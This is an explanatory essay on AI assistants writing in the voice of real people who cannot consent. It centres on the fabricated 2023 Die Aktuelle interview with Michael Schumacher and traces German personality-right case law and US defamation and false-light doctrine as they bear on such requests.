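# How AI assistants should handle requests to speak as real people who cannot consent

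## Requests to speak as a real person, and the Schumacher interview

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write in somebody else's voice. An employee may want to practise a hard conversation with an assistant playing the boss, or a comedian may want a speech in a prime minister's voice. The person imitated is often alive and has not agreed to it. Some people cannot agree, because a brain injury or dementia has left them unable to make or communicate a decision. Lawyers, AI companies and users disagree about when such writing wrongs the person, and German, American and European Union law are based on different ideas of what the wrong would be. A German magazine produced an early and widely reported case in 2023.

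### The interview in Die Aktuelle

On 15 April 2023, the German weekly magazine Die Aktuelle, published by Funke Mediengruppe, put a smiling Michael Schumacher on its cover and announced his first interview. Schumacher, a seven-time Formula One champion, suffered a severe brain injury while skiing in the French Alps in December 2013. He has not appeared in public since, and his family keeps his medical condition private, so a real interview would have been the "world sensation" the magazine called it. *Michael Schumacher's family wins compensation for fake AI 'interview'* (Baker, 2024) quotes the magazine's promise of "answers from him!" instead of "meagre, nebulous half-sentences from friends". The cover also carried the line "It sounds deceptively real", which Digital Trends described as printed in much smaller type than the headline.

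In the answers, "Schumacher" talked about his injuries, his months in an artificial coma and how the accident had affected his wife and children, which were the subjects the family had kept most private.

The editors disclosed that a machine had produced the answers only in the last third of the article, according to the German Press Council, the voluntary body through which the country's press regulates itself. Even then they were coy. In the closing lines, which Baker quotes, the magazine asked whether Schumacher had really said everything himself and replied that the interview had been "online", on a page that "has to do with artificial intelligence". Gordon (2023), in *Michael Schumacher’s family is planning legal action against a German tabloid*, reports that the editors also suggested that "someone from the family, carers, or employers" might have trained the chatbot, or even Schumacher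 himself "from the hospital bed". A reader who reached the disclosure could therefore still think that the answers had some connection with him.

The chatbot was almost certainly on Character.AI, where users build bots that imitate celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters. Digital Trends reported that the article itself revealed this. Gordon relied on other media reports and on screenshots that appeared to come from the platform. None of these accounts includes confirmation from the company.

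On 20 April, days after the article appeared, the family confirmed that it planned legal action. DW's *German editor fired over AI-created Schumacher 'interview'* (2023) reported that on 21 April Funke apologised to the family and removed Anne Hoffmann, who had edited the magazine since 2009. Funke's managing director for magazines, Bianca Pohlmann, called the article "tasteless and misleading".

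In June the Press Council issued a public reprimand (Deutscher Presserat, *Presserat rügt Clickbaiting, Schleichwerbung und Sensationsberichterstattung*, 2023). It found that the magazine had seriously breached the press code's duty of truthfulness by badly misleading its readers, which put the credibility of the press at risk. It also found that the supposed interview violated Schumacher's dignity.

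### The settlement and the labour court

In May 2024, news broke that the family had received money, and most reports made it sound as if a Munich court had ordered the magazine to compensate them. Newsday's *Michael Schumacher's family wins legal case against publisher over fake AI interview* quoted no judgment. It cited a short email from the family's spokesperson, Sabine Kehm, confirming that legal action had succeeded, and gave the sum as "reportedly" 200,000 euros. The Cyprus Mail mentioned a judgment and a settlement together, as "a Munich Labour Court judgement and settlement", and so did Baker.

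That would be strange, since German labour courts deal with disputes between employers and employees. Jedikovska, in *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview*, describes two separate disputes. The family threatened Funke with legal action, and Funke settled and paid. Hoffmann, the editor, sued Funke over her dismissal, and the details of the settlement came out during her case. The labour court confirmed that a settlement existed, but its ruling was about the dismissal, which it held was disproportionate.

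The court's reasons mostly concerned communication within Funke and had little to do with chatbots. Funke and the family had discussed ending coverage of Schumacher to reduce a compensation payment, but nobody at Funke had told Hoffmann, who kept running stories about him. The court thought that clear guidelines on such restrictions should have existed. (Those talks presumably concerned earlier stories, since Funke removed Hoffmann within days of the interview.) Funke appealed to the higher labour court, and the appeal was still pending when Jedikovska wrote in 2024.

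Neither proceeding produced a ruling on whether the interview was lawful. The labour court considered it only as a ground for dismissal, and a finding that Funke went too far in sacking the editor does not make the article lawful. Because Funke settled, no civil court decided whether the article infringed Schumacher's personality right, which in German law is a person's general right to have their dignity respected and to decide how they are presented to others. The 200,000 euros Funke paid to end the dispute are weak evidence of what a judge would have awarded, although German courts had awarded damages for invented interviews decades before chatbots existed, and Funke's lawyers will have known that.

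The family had lost an earlier lawsuit against the same magazine. In 2014 Die Aktuelle put Schumacher and his wife Corinna on its cover under the word "Awake", for an article about other people who had come out of comas. On another cover, the magazine claimed that Corinna had found happiness in "a new love", but the story was about the couple's daughter. Corinna sued over that cover, and a court dismissed her claim in 2015. In all these cases the magazine used its covers to suggest things that the articles contradicted. In 2023 it also printed sentences beginning with "I" under Schumacher's name. One lost lawsuit and one settlement cannot prove that the use of the first person explains the different outcomes, but it is the most obvious difference between the cases.

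That leaves the Press Council's reprimand as the nearest thing to a decision on the merits, and it rests on two complaints. The first is that the magazine deceived its readers, which a plain notice on the cover would have prevented. The second is about Schumacher himself, and it is much less clear that a notice would have helped him. Honest labelling removes most of the wrong if the problem was that strangers believed false things about his recovery, but very little if it was that other people decided what he "says" about the worst event of his life.

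### What voicing is

Voicing is writing first-person words and presenting them as those of a real, identifiable person. A description such as "the chancellor" is enough to identify the person, and so is "my boss" if the reader knows who that is. Text counts as voicing if its "I" refers to that person, even if nobody believes the person said it, so parody and role-play in a private chat both count. The term does not imply that the practice is wrong.

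Quotation and paraphrase look similar to voicing a person. Quotation reproduces words the person said or wrote, so others can check it against a record. This includes translated interviews, but an invented quotation is voicing, even in quotation marks. A paraphrase reports in the third person what someone has said, so the writer is clearly the speaker. "Schumacher has said that he values his privacy" may be inaccurate, but it does not present Schumacher as the speaker.

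An assistant can imitate a person's style without speaking as that person. If a user asks for a short story in the clipped sentences of a living novelist, the narrator is not the novelist. If the user then asks for a diary entry in which that novelist reflects on her divorce, the assistant would be voicing her, even if the prose style is identical.

Authorised ghostwriting is the hardest to distinguish, because the writing itself is the same. A speechwriter writes first-person sentences that a minister has never said. The minister then reads them, changes some, and makes the words her own by delivering the speech. Ghostwriting differs because the text is only a proposal until the person it speaks for, who could refuse it, adopts it.

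The person who typed questions to the Schumacher bot on Character.AI knew that a chatbot was answering. The magazine then printed the same answers for readers who did not know. The answers were written in Schumacher's voice in both places, but most of the harm that people objected to came from the magazine's publication of them.

### How consent can be missing

Usually, nobody has asked the real person for consent. When a user rehearses a conversation with their boss, for example, the boss doesn't know about it. Such a person might well agree if asked, and can deny the words if they ever cause trouble.

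Others have refused, either for one text or generally, as when a public figure gives no interviews at all. Writing the interview anyway overrides a decision the person has made, which is more serious than failing to ask for one. General refusals are hard to interpret, though. In a 2021 documentary from which Baker quotes, Corinna Schumacher recalled that her husband always used to say "private is private". We can learn a good deal about his attitude from this motto, but it is about private life, and he was not thinking of chatbots when he said it.

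Children can have firm views about what others write in their name, but their parents generally decide for them, giving the child's opinion more weight as the child grows up. A mother who wants a birthday poem "from" her toddler has that authority, while a classmate who wants a confession "from" a boy in his year does not. Children can also object, once they are adults, to what others published in their name when they were six.

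Incapacitated people are living people who, through illness or injury, cannot make or communicate the decision in question. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone with early dementia may be unable to manage an investment but able to say whether she wants her name on an article. A person who lacks capacity for the decision cannot be asked beforehand and cannot correct the record or complain afterwards. Relatives or a guardian may have authority to decide some things on the person's behalf, but the extent of that authority is a separate question.

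A person may also have consented only to a different use of their work. A scientist who publishes papers has agreed that people may read, cite and criticise them, but this does not mean she has agreed to appear as a talking adviser in somebody's software.

### Six requests

The requests below differ in why consent is missing and in who will read the result.

| Request to the assistant | State of consent | Who reads the words |
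|---|---|---|
| Play my boss so that I can rehearse asking for a raise | Nobody has asked the boss | The user |
| Write a satirical monologue by a sitting head of government | Nobody has asked, and the politician might well refuse | The public |
| Write a magazine interview with an athlete who can no longer speak | The athlete is incapacitated | The magazine's readers |
| Answer as my father, who has advanced dementia: does he want to move to a care home? | The father is incapacitated | The family, and perhaps his doctors |
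| Give users of a writing product feedback "by" named living professors | Nobody has asked the professors | Customers |
| Draft a quote from our director for a press release | The director will see it before release | The press office, then the director |

The rehearsal seems harmless, and its main danger is that the user treats it as a prediction of what the boss will say. An assistant that has read three sentences about the boss will produce a plausible manager who may be nothing like the real one. The monologue's audience normally knows it is invented, and mockery of the powerful has a strong claim to protection. The main risk is that an extract later circulates without the title, and readers may think the person really said it.

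The requested interview with the athlete is like the Die Aktuelle case, except that the request specifies that the athlete cannot agree or refuse. Outsiders do not know whether Schumacher could have done so, because his family has not disclosed whether he can communicate.

The question to the father is the most uncomfortable of the six because the answer could help to decide where he lives for the rest of his life. This is so even though the readers are few, the motive is probably love, and everyone involved knows that a machine is writing. The assistant can base its answer only on what the family has told it. If a son who favours the care home describes his father as sociable and afraid of being a burden, the "father" will very likely say yes, and the son will be reading his own opinion as if it were his father's.

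The objection to the feedback product is that a company sells the professors' names and authority, while they may be blamed for poor advice they never gave. This applies even though nobody attacks the professors and the advice may be good. Communications offices routinely draft press quotes, but the practice depends on the director approving the words. If the release goes out before the director has read it, the quotation is fabricated.

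### What an assistant can do besides comply or refuse

An assistant can write what the user wants, refuse all or part of the request, or choose from many responses in between.

The assistant can add a notice that AI generated the words or that the person named did not speak them. The notice's wording and position matter a lot, as the last third of the Die Aktuelle article shows. Readers would see a heading such as "Invented interview: Michael Schumacher took no part" before they started reading, but they could miss or misread a riddle in the closing lines. The assistant also has little control over what happens next, since a user can easily delete the notice.

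The assistant can switch to the third person. For the care-home question, it might write that the father, by his children's account, disliked hospitals and wanted to stay near his garden, and then give the reasons for and against the move. This helps the family think while making clear whose account it is. The same switch would ruin the rehearsal, because the user needs someone who answers back. Writing in the third person also doesn't make it safe to invent facts, since a sentence like "Schumacher spent months in a coma" is a factual claim about a living man's health and needs a source.

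The assistant can use documented quotations. Schumacher gave interviews throughout his racing career, and a magazine could print a selection with the date and place of each. Professors have published work on how to write, and a product could cite it accurately. Language models sometimes invent quotations, so the assistant has to work from a text it can show the user. There will be nothing to quote on questions the person never addressed, including everything that happened after an injury.

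Or the assistant can ask "Who will read this?" and "Has she agreed?" The user can answer in a few seconds, and for the press quote the answers are enough to decide whether to write it. The assistant usually cannot check them, and a user intent on deception will lie. But many users have not thought about the other person, and the questions may be enough to make them change the request. Asking every time would be tiresome, particularly for someone who only wants to practise asking for a raise.

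## The view that invented words need the person's consent: German personality law

German judges ruled on invented interviews sixty years before chatbots could write them. Their rulings rest on the idea that people decide for themselves how they appear to others. Anyone who attributes invented words to a person takes that choice away, even if the words are harmless or kind.

Suppose a violinist has chosen not to give interviews, and a newspaper invents one in which she speaks warmly of her rivals. Her reputation may even improve, but the public now believes she gave an interview. To correct this, she would have to speak publicly on a subject she preferred to leave alone, and she would look ungracious. Readers may also hold her to the remarks later, because people treat a quotation as evidence of what someone thinks. On this view, the newspaper wronged her by speaking for her, and only her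 consent could have made that acceptable.

### How the courts built the right

No German statute sets out the general personality right. The Civil Code, in force since 1900, allows damages for injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or an "other right". Until after the Second World War, the courts refused to count reputation or privacy among these other rights. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, reversed this position in 1954.

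In that case, as Amelung recounts in *Damage Awards for Infringement of Privacy*, a lawyer wrote to a weekly to demand corrections to an article about his client Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the Reichsbank under Hitler. The weekly printed a shortened version as a letter to the editor. Although the words were the lawyer's own, this made him seem to be taking a personal stand for Schacht. He sued and won a correction.

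The judges reasoned from the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 2 guarantees the free development of one's personality. The judges held that everyone must respect these guarantees in daily life, so the right that follows from them counts as an "other right" under the Civil Code. Amelung points out that this step is open to dispute, because constitutional rights mainly protect citizens against the state rather than against private parties such as a magazine.

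The Civil Code allows payment for non-financial harm only where a statute provides for it, and no statute did so for the personality right. In 1958 the Bundesgerichtshof nevertheless awarded 10,000 Deutsche Mark to an amateur rider whose photograph had appeared without his permission in an advertisement for a potency remedy. It reasoned that the right would be worth little without compensation, but limited such awards to serious injuries that no other remedy can repair.

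### The invented interview with Princess Soraya

A magazine publisher challenged this judge-made remedy in the case of Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. In April 1961, a German weekly ran a supposed interview with her on its front page. A freelance journalist had made up all of it, including intimate details of her life, and the publisher had not checked whether any conversation took place. In July, the weekly ran another story about her, with a short statement from her that there had been no interview. She sued. A civil court awarded her 15,000 marks, and two higher courts upheld the award.

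The publisher then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews whether other courts have respected the Basic Law. The publisher argued that judges had taken over the legislature's power by awarding compensation the Civil Code ruled out, and that the award violated press freedom. In *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), the court rejected both arguments. It held that judges may go beyond the wording of a statute where the values of the constitution require it and the written law has a gap.

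The decision matters mostly for the remedy. The publisher did not dispute that the law protects a person's personality right, and nobody defended inventing an interview about a woman's private life. The question is harder when the invented words are about something public and do not discredit the person.

### Eppler: harmless words

That question came up in the 1976 election campaign in Baden-Württemberg. The Christian Democrats gave their local speakers a model speech claiming that Erhard Eppler, the Social Democrats' leader in the state, wanted to test how much strain the economy could bear. Eppler replied that he had never said this, literally or in substance, and asked for an injunction.

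The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) contains the fullest statement of the consent view in German law. The remark at issue was not dishonourable and revealed nothing private, but the court held that falsely attributing it to someone could still infringe their personality right if it impaired their "self-defined social image". The court based this on self-determination, under which people decide how to present themselves to others, including whether and how to share their own statements.

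Judges therefore cannot ask whether the invented words fit the person's public reputation. The appeal court had thought the sentence would do Eppler no harm. If it had found that he never said it but dismissed the claim because the words suited him anyway, it would have violated the constitution by replacing his picture of himself with its own.

Eppler still lost, because the appeal court could not establish whether he had made the remark and put the burden of proof on him. The constitutional judges accepted this. They conceded that it is hard to prove one never said something, but reasoned that the other side has to specify when, how and to whom the person said it, and the person can then challenge those details. The Christian Democrats had given such details, and Eppler had not disproved them. In its *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 1998* (1998), on false claims that somebody belongs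 to a group, the Federal Constitutional Court added that courts may not bar a person altogether from showing that a damaging factual claim is false. Proof is usually less of a problem with machine-written words, since nobody can name an occasion on which the person said them.

The court's reasoning seems to cover flattering words too, since the person's own view is decisive. But the attribution still has to impair the image the person wants to present, so a trivial invented pleasantry might not be enough. The famous claimants who won money had also suffered more than a harmless misattribution. A weekly had printed invented details of Soraya's private life, and an advertiser had used the rider's picture to sell a potency remedy. The claim that flattery can wrong someone therefore rests more on the court's reasoning than on any award.

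### Böll: why free speech does not cover false quotations

The Federal Constitutional Court issued its *BVerfGE 54, 208 1 BvR 797/78 Böll-decision* (1980) on the same day as Eppler. In November 1974 terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's highest regular court. After a report on the funeral, a television commentator accused intellectuals of preparing the ground for the violence. He named the novelist Heinrich Böll and supported the charge with quotations. He told viewers that Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only remnants of rotting power defended with "ratlike rage", and had accused it of hunting terrorists mercilessly.

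Böll sued for 100,000 marks. An appeal court awarded him 40,000, but the Bundesgerichtshof overturned the award. The court accepted that Böll had never called the state a dungheap, but thought this invention added little to the attack. It treated the other two quotations as accurate because an average reader of his speech and his magazine article could defensibly have understood him that way.

The constitutional judges rejected the average-reader test because it replaced what Böll had chosen to express with a stranger's reading of him, and an ambiguous text allows many readings. They also reasoned that a false quotation does more damage than a harsh opinion, because viewers can discount a commentator's opinion but take a quotation as fact. The commentator is then using the person's supposed words as evidence against him.

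The court gave two reasons why freedom of opinion, guaranteed by Article 5, does not protect misquotation. First, false information does not help the public form its opinions. Second, quoting correctly is easy. The press could not do its work if courts left journalists no room for error on facts that are hard to check under time pressure, but journalists do not need that room when they copy somebody's words.

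Critics may still offer a hostile reading of an ambiguous statement, as long as they make clear that the reading is theirs. The commentator could have told viewers that, in his view, Böll's speech amounted to contempt for the state, and this would have taken no extra airtime. The court set the judgment aside and sent the case back.

Böll is directly relevant to chatbots. An assistant that reads a senator's speeches and then writes "I believe the border should close" in her name is interpreting her. If the sentence appears as her own statement, readers cannot tell that it is an interpretation. "Her speeches suggest that she would close the border" conveys the same content and lets readers check it against the speeches.

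### Caroline of Monaco: making invention expensive

German courts returned to invented interviews in the 1990s. A magazine publisher announced on a front page that Princess Caroline of Monaco "speaks for the first time" about sadness and her search for happiness. The publisher knew she had refused to be interviewed. The conversation, about her private life and psychological condition, was fictitious, and other articles contained false statements about plans to remarry.

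The Bundesgerichtshof's *BGHZ 128,1* (1994) upheld an order to print a retraction on a magazine's cover. The publisher objected that the false statements had appeared inside the magazine, and that press freedom lets it decide what goes on its covers. The judges replied that the core of the falsehood had also been on the front page. A retraction must reach roughly the same people as the original, including "news-stand readers" who see the cover and never buy the magazine. To balance this against press freedom, the judges allowed smaller type than the original headline, which left room for other stories.

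The Bundesgerichtshof also thought the compensation was too low. It held that the lower court was wrong to refuse to consider the publisher's commercial motive, because a publisher that earns more from an invented interview than it pays in damages has no reason to stop. The court treated the profit as one factor in setting the damages and did not order the publisher to hand it over. The sum must be a real deterrent, but not so large that it unduly restricts press freedom.

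On reconsideration, the Hamburg court raised the award for three publications from 30,000 to 180,000 marks, then the highest ever for an infringement of the personality right, according to Amelung. The presiding judge of the Bundesgerichtshof's panel later said that damages for pain and suffering "should be painful for the publisher". Many German lawyers disliked this, because in their tradition deterrence belongs to criminal law and damages are meant to compensate for a loss. The criticism has some merit, but without deterrence the rule would be hard to enforce against a magazine that could budget for an occasional payment to a celebrity.

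### Künast and the quotation that kept coming back

An invented quotation today rarely stays with one publisher. In a 2010 television discussion, the author Thilo Sarrazin got the surname of the politician Aygül Özkan wrong. Renate Künast, a Green politician, told him that integration begins with him remembering Özkan's name. A false version later spread on Facebook, in which she told him that integration begins with Germans learning Turkish. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) traces the false version to this exchange and reports that Künast published a correction as early as 2015.

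The correction did not help much. Users kept uploading the sentence with Künast's picture, in different layouts and at new web addresses, sometimes with insults. Facebook's owner, Meta, deleted the posts she reported but left many others up. In April 2021 she sued to make the company find and remove the rest, with support from HateAid (2025), an organisation that helps people who face online abuse.

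She won in Frankfurt in April 2022. The regional court ordered Meta to find and delete all variants with the same core content, without her having to report each one, and awarded her 10,000 euros. In January 2024 the appeal court largely upheld the order but overturned the award. The Bundesgerichtshof heard the case in February 2025 and waited for the EU Court of Justice to decide Russmedia, a case about online marketplaces.

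On 27 October 2026 the German judges stayed the case again and sent the EU court questions on six points, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook* reports. The questions include how far a social network is responsible under data protection law for what users post, and whether it must search for similar posts only automatically or also have people check them. Künast told the court that a private person cannot hire thirty people to search the world for such posts, according to Nicolaus.

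The open questions concern Meta's duties. Both Frankfurt courts sided with Künast on removal, and under Böll the false quotation is an easy case. Künast denied the quotation in 2015 and was still in court eleven years later, which weakens the common argument that consent is unnecessary for people who can still speak because they can deny false quotations.

### Satire, novels and the balancing of interests

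German courts do not require consent for every sentence written in another person's voice. When words affect someone's personality right, the courts usually weigh that person's interest against the speaker's freedom before ruling the words unlawful. Protection is strongest for intimate matters such as sex and illness, and weaker for what someone does in public. False quotations are hard to defend because, after Böll, the speaker has little claim to freedom of expression to weigh against the person's interest.

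Satire is different because its audience does not take the words as a report. Following a method that goes back to a 1928 ruling of the Imperial Court, German judges separate the satirist's message from its exaggerated form and judge each separately, with more tolerance for the form. If a comedian has the chancellor say "I sold the railways because I hate trains", the message is an opinion about transport policy, which the comedian may express. Satire may not violate human dignity, however, and in 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a caricaturist who had drawn Franz Josef Strauß, then premier of Bavaria, as a copulating pig.

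The details of a satire also have to be recognisable as satire. In 2005 the same court ruled on a satirical photomontage of Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom. The montage as a whole was obviously a joke, but the magazine had also altered the proportions of his face too slightly for viewers to notice. The court held that freedom of opinion does not protect such a hidden falsification merely because it is part of a satire. A plausible sentence in an absurd monologue could raise the same problem, especially if somebody posts it alone.

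Maxim Biller's novel *Esra* is about a love affair, and Biller's former partner and her mother recognised themselves in two of the characters. The civil courts banned the book. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court started from the presumption that a novel is fiction, not a report about real people. But it held that the more closely a character resembles a recognisable person, and the deeper the story goes into private life, the more the author has to change. The mother's portrayal, though harsh, did not justify a ban, but the court upheld the ban because the novel described the former partner's sex life and her child's life-threatening illness.

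*Esra* therefore shows that labelling a text as fiction does not always protect its author. Readers knew the book was a novel, but one of the two women still won because readers might believe the intimate parts, or at least picture her in them. An openly fictional diary in which a living novelist reflects on her divorce would be risky for the same reason.

Private role-play seems to fall outside these cases. The Eppler judgment protects people's choice of how to present themselves to third parties or the public. An employee who rehearses a pay negotiation with an imitation of his boss is the only reader, and he knows that a machine wrote the answers. If he sends the transcript to colleagues as the boss's real opinion, the boss would have grounds to sue.

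### What survives death

The dead keep only part of this protection. In *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the Federal Constitutional Court left in place an injunction against Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose main character resembles the late actor Gustaf Gründgens. Gründgens's adopted son had won the injunction. But the judges based the protection on Article 1 alone, since only a living person can freely develop a personality. Relatives can still enforce a claim, but only against degradation and gross distortion of the dead person's life.

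The dispute over Helmut Kohl's quotations shows what is lost when the person dies. A journalist had recorded conversations with the former chancellor to ghostwrite his memoirs. In October 2014, he and a co-author published a book full of blunt remarks that they attributed to the tapes. Kohl had told the publisher five days earlier that he did not agree to the use of his quotations. A Cologne court awarded him one million euros in April 2017, but he died that June, before the judgment was final.

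The Bundesgerichtshof decided in 2021 that his widow could not inherit the claim, because this kind of compensation is mainly meant to give the injured person satisfaction, which a dead person cannot receive. The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) let that result stand. Relatives can still seek injunctions, and the Bundesgerichtshof's *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999) lets heirs claim damages for unauthorised commercial use of a name or picture. But a publisher sued by an elderly or very ill person still benefits from delaying the case.

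None of these reductions applies to incapacitated people. They are alive, and they keep their dignity and personality right even when they cannot exercise them. They do need capacity for practical steps, such as hiring a lawyer or telling a court how they want to appear.

### The Schumacher interview under these rules

No civil court ruled on the Die Aktuelle interview, but under these precedents Schumacher would very likely have won. The magazine attributed first-person answers about his health and family to him and used them to sell copies. Soraya and Caroline won their cases over the same kind of private matter.

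Funke's best defence would have been its disclosure, a hint on the cover and an admission late in the article. But the Bundesgerichtshof held in *VI ZR 426/24* (2025) that a claimant can get an injunction if one reasonable reading of an ambiguous statement infringes the personality right. Many people at a news-stand could reasonably have thought that Schumacher had spoken, so an injunction should have been easy to get.

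Monetary compensation is harder to win, because the court has to choose the reading more favorable to the publisher. Funke could have argued that anyone who read to the end knew that Schumacher had said nothing. A court might have answered that the cover was a separate publication. The Caroline judgment supports this, since under it a retraction must also reach people who see only the cover. It would have been easy to show that the injury was serious, and a retraction would hardly have made up for inventing a man's statements about his own coma.

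The reported settlement of 200,000 euros looks plausible next to Caroline's award of 180,000 marks for three publications. Her award equals about 92,000 euros at the official conversion rate, before adjusting for the nearly three decades of inflation between the two payments.

The case would have been closer if the magazine's cover had said that the answers were invented. Under Böll, a clear notice turns a false quotation into the writer's own contribution, and the magazine would not have deceived its readers. But an interpretation in the Böll sense starts from something the person said, and Schumacher had said nothing in public since his accident. *Esra* suggests that the complaint about his dignity would survive the notice, because the answers dealt with his illness and his marriage. Soraya and Caroline don't settle whether it would, because readers in those cases had no warning.

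Under Eppler, the case depends on how the person wants to appear, but an incapacitated person may be unable to say. A court would then have to rely on the person's earlier choices. Schumacher's case is easier than most because he long insisted on privacy.

### Would a consent rule let politicians veto criticism?

The Federal Constitutional Court has repeatedly held that the right to decide how one appears to others does not entitle people to be portrayed only as they see themselves or would like others to see them. Eppler, for example, could not have used it to forbid descriptions of his economic policy merely because they were unfriendly.

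German law leaves critics a great deal of room. In *VI ZR 194/23* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof considered disparaging criticism that a press outlet had presented as the result of its own research. It held that the criticism does not become unlawful just because the research offers too little factual support for it. Freedom of opinion also protects opinions that are "wrong" or given without reasons. The commentator who attacked Böll could have kept his whole argument about intellectuals and terrorism, since the constitutional judges objected only to how he presented Böll's words.

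People also cannot easily disown what they really said. A politician who regrets a sentence has no remedy against a newspaper that quotes it correctly and in context. Eppler lost because he could not prove that he had not made the remark. In a later dispute over press quotations, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused to hear a woman's complaint because the Bundesgerichtshof had applied the Böll principles properly.

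So the veto covers only texts that present invented words as real, and critics lose little without them. A user can still have an assistant attack a minister's housing policy in the third person, with real quotations and as harshly as he likes. A made-up confession in which the minister admits to despising tenants needs the minister's consent, unless readers will see that it is satire.

Even so, the rule can deter lawful speech. The court in Böll admitted that judges may find it hard to tell a faithful quotation from a distorted one, and a small publisher cannot know in advance how they will decide. Damages large enough to deter a magazine group would ruin a blogger. The claimants in the leading cases were princesses, a party leader and a famous novelist, who had the money or standing to fight through several courts. A lawyer's letter from someone like that can make a cautious editor drop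 a lawful parody. These problems mostly affect satire written in the first person, because its author depends on a court agreeing that readers would get the joke.

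## The view that only believed falsehoods wrong a person: US defamation law and satire

American law starts from the speaker's freedom and expects the person who objects to show a falsehood and some damage. On this view, invented words wrong a person only if readers take them as fact and that belief harms her. A senator given an invented quote has suffered no loss that a court could remedy if nobody thinks she said it, and if people believe it but it does her no harm, they are merely mistaken about her.

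Defenders of this view worry most that a wider rule would restrict other people's writing. Parodies, historical novels and television dramas about living politicians contain words that the real people never spoke. A columnist may invent a phone call between two ministers to make a point about their policy. If such writing needed the consent of the people portrayed, those with the most to hide would refuse most often.

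### What a claimant has to prove

The details of defamation law vary by state, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her to someone else, that he was at least careless about its truth, and that the statement injured her reputation. Some statements, such as testimony in court, are exempt, and the law presumes injury for some kinds of accusation. California defines libel, or written defamation, as a falsehood that exposes someone to "hatred, contempt, ridicule, or obloquy", makes others shun her, or tends to injure her in her occupation.

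When a quotation is invented, the false statement is usually that the person said it. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court described two ways an invented quotation can damage a reputation. It may contain a false fact, as when an official "admits" to a conviction he does not have. Or it may make the speaker look bad just for having said it. The court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, Lennon could have sued whether or not the Beatles were more popular. The court added that people readily believe a quotation in which someone condemns himself, because few people admit to damaging things that aren't true.

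Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials and public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court concedes that the phrase is misleading, because spite has nothing to do with it. Carelessness is not enough. The defendant must have had serious doubts about the truth and published anyway, and the claimant needs "clear and convincing" evidence of this, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The justification is that people who argue about public affairs inevitably get things wrong, and publishers who had to pay for every mistake would hold back true stories they could not prove.

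Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court explained the difference partly by saying that public figures can answer back through the media and have generally chosen a life that invites scrutiny.

Actual malice is easy to prove against someone who invents a quotation, since he knows he invented it, but much harder to prove against people who repeat it. Suppose an editor asks a chatbot what a governor has said about schools and prints the quotation it makes up, believing it is real. The editor has been careless, but the governor would probably lose a suit against him. It is a separate question whether the chatbot's maker could be liable, as a radio host argued in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

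### False light

A second tort, called false light, comes closer to covering an invented quotation that does no damage. It developed as a branch of privacy law and compensates people for the distress of having the public see them as something they are not. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, the defendant must have widely publicized a false impression of the person, knowing that it was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The impression must also be highly offensive to a reasonable person.

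The impression can be favourable. The *Restatement* gives the example of a film about a war hero that invents a private life for him, including a romance. The hero can sue even though his reputation is intact. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a widow whose husband had died in a bridge collapse. A Cleveland reporter had visited her home while she was out, then described her expression and her refusal to talk as if he had met her.

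A pleasant, harmless sentence would rarely count as highly offensive, though, and private role-play gets no publicity. Some states, including New York, also don't recognise the false-light tort. The supreme courts of Texas in 1994 and Florida in 2008 rejected it, reasoning that it largely duplicates defamation but lacks some of defamation law's safeguards for speakers. An invented interview that was intrusive but flattering could therefore support a false-light claim in California but not in Texas.

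### Masson: when a changed quotation becomes false

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him over his theories about Freud. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for a long article that The New Yorker published in December 1983. Much of it was presented as direct quotation from Masson, and he came across as vain and foolish. He sued for libel over quotations that did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said that some of their conversations were not taped and that she had typed up her notes of them.

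The Supreme Court held that a deliberate change to a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning". Masson had argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar and syntax should count. The court thought this too strict because reporters reconstruct sentences from notes and make rambling answers readable, knowing that the words are not exact.

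Malcolm had quoted Masson as saying that two senior figures, Kurt Eissler and Anna Freud, enjoyed his company in private but treated him "like an intellectual gigolo" whom one does not take out in public. On the tape, he said that they considered him "a private asset but a public liability" and that he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with him. Although the two versions are similar, the court read "intellectual gigolo" as describing someone who gives up his intellectual integrity for money or other gain, which being junior does not imply. A jury could therefore find that the meaning had changed materially. Malcolm also quoted Masson as saying that he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better", when on tape he had said that he "just liked it". The court considered that difference immaterial.

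The lower courts had dismissed the case partly because they saw Malcolm's versions as rational interpretations of what Masson said. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because, as the German judges had reasoned in Böll, an author who uses quotation marks is no longer offering an interpretation. If courts protected every defensible paraphrase in quotation marks, readers could not trust any quotation, and public figures would become warier of talking to journalists. The court accepted that some works, such as a docudrama or a book whose author says she recreated conversations from memory, warn readers that the quotations may not be exact.

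The two courts still protect different things: the German one a person's chosen image, the American one his reputation.

Justice Byron White would have treated every knowing misquotation as actual malice. He complained that under the majority's test a reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". But he still thought a judge should dismiss a suit over a harmless misquotation, such as if Malcolm had written that Masson said he wore contact lenses when he had never mentioned his eyes.

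Masson's victory only allowed his case to go to trial. It was tried twice, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

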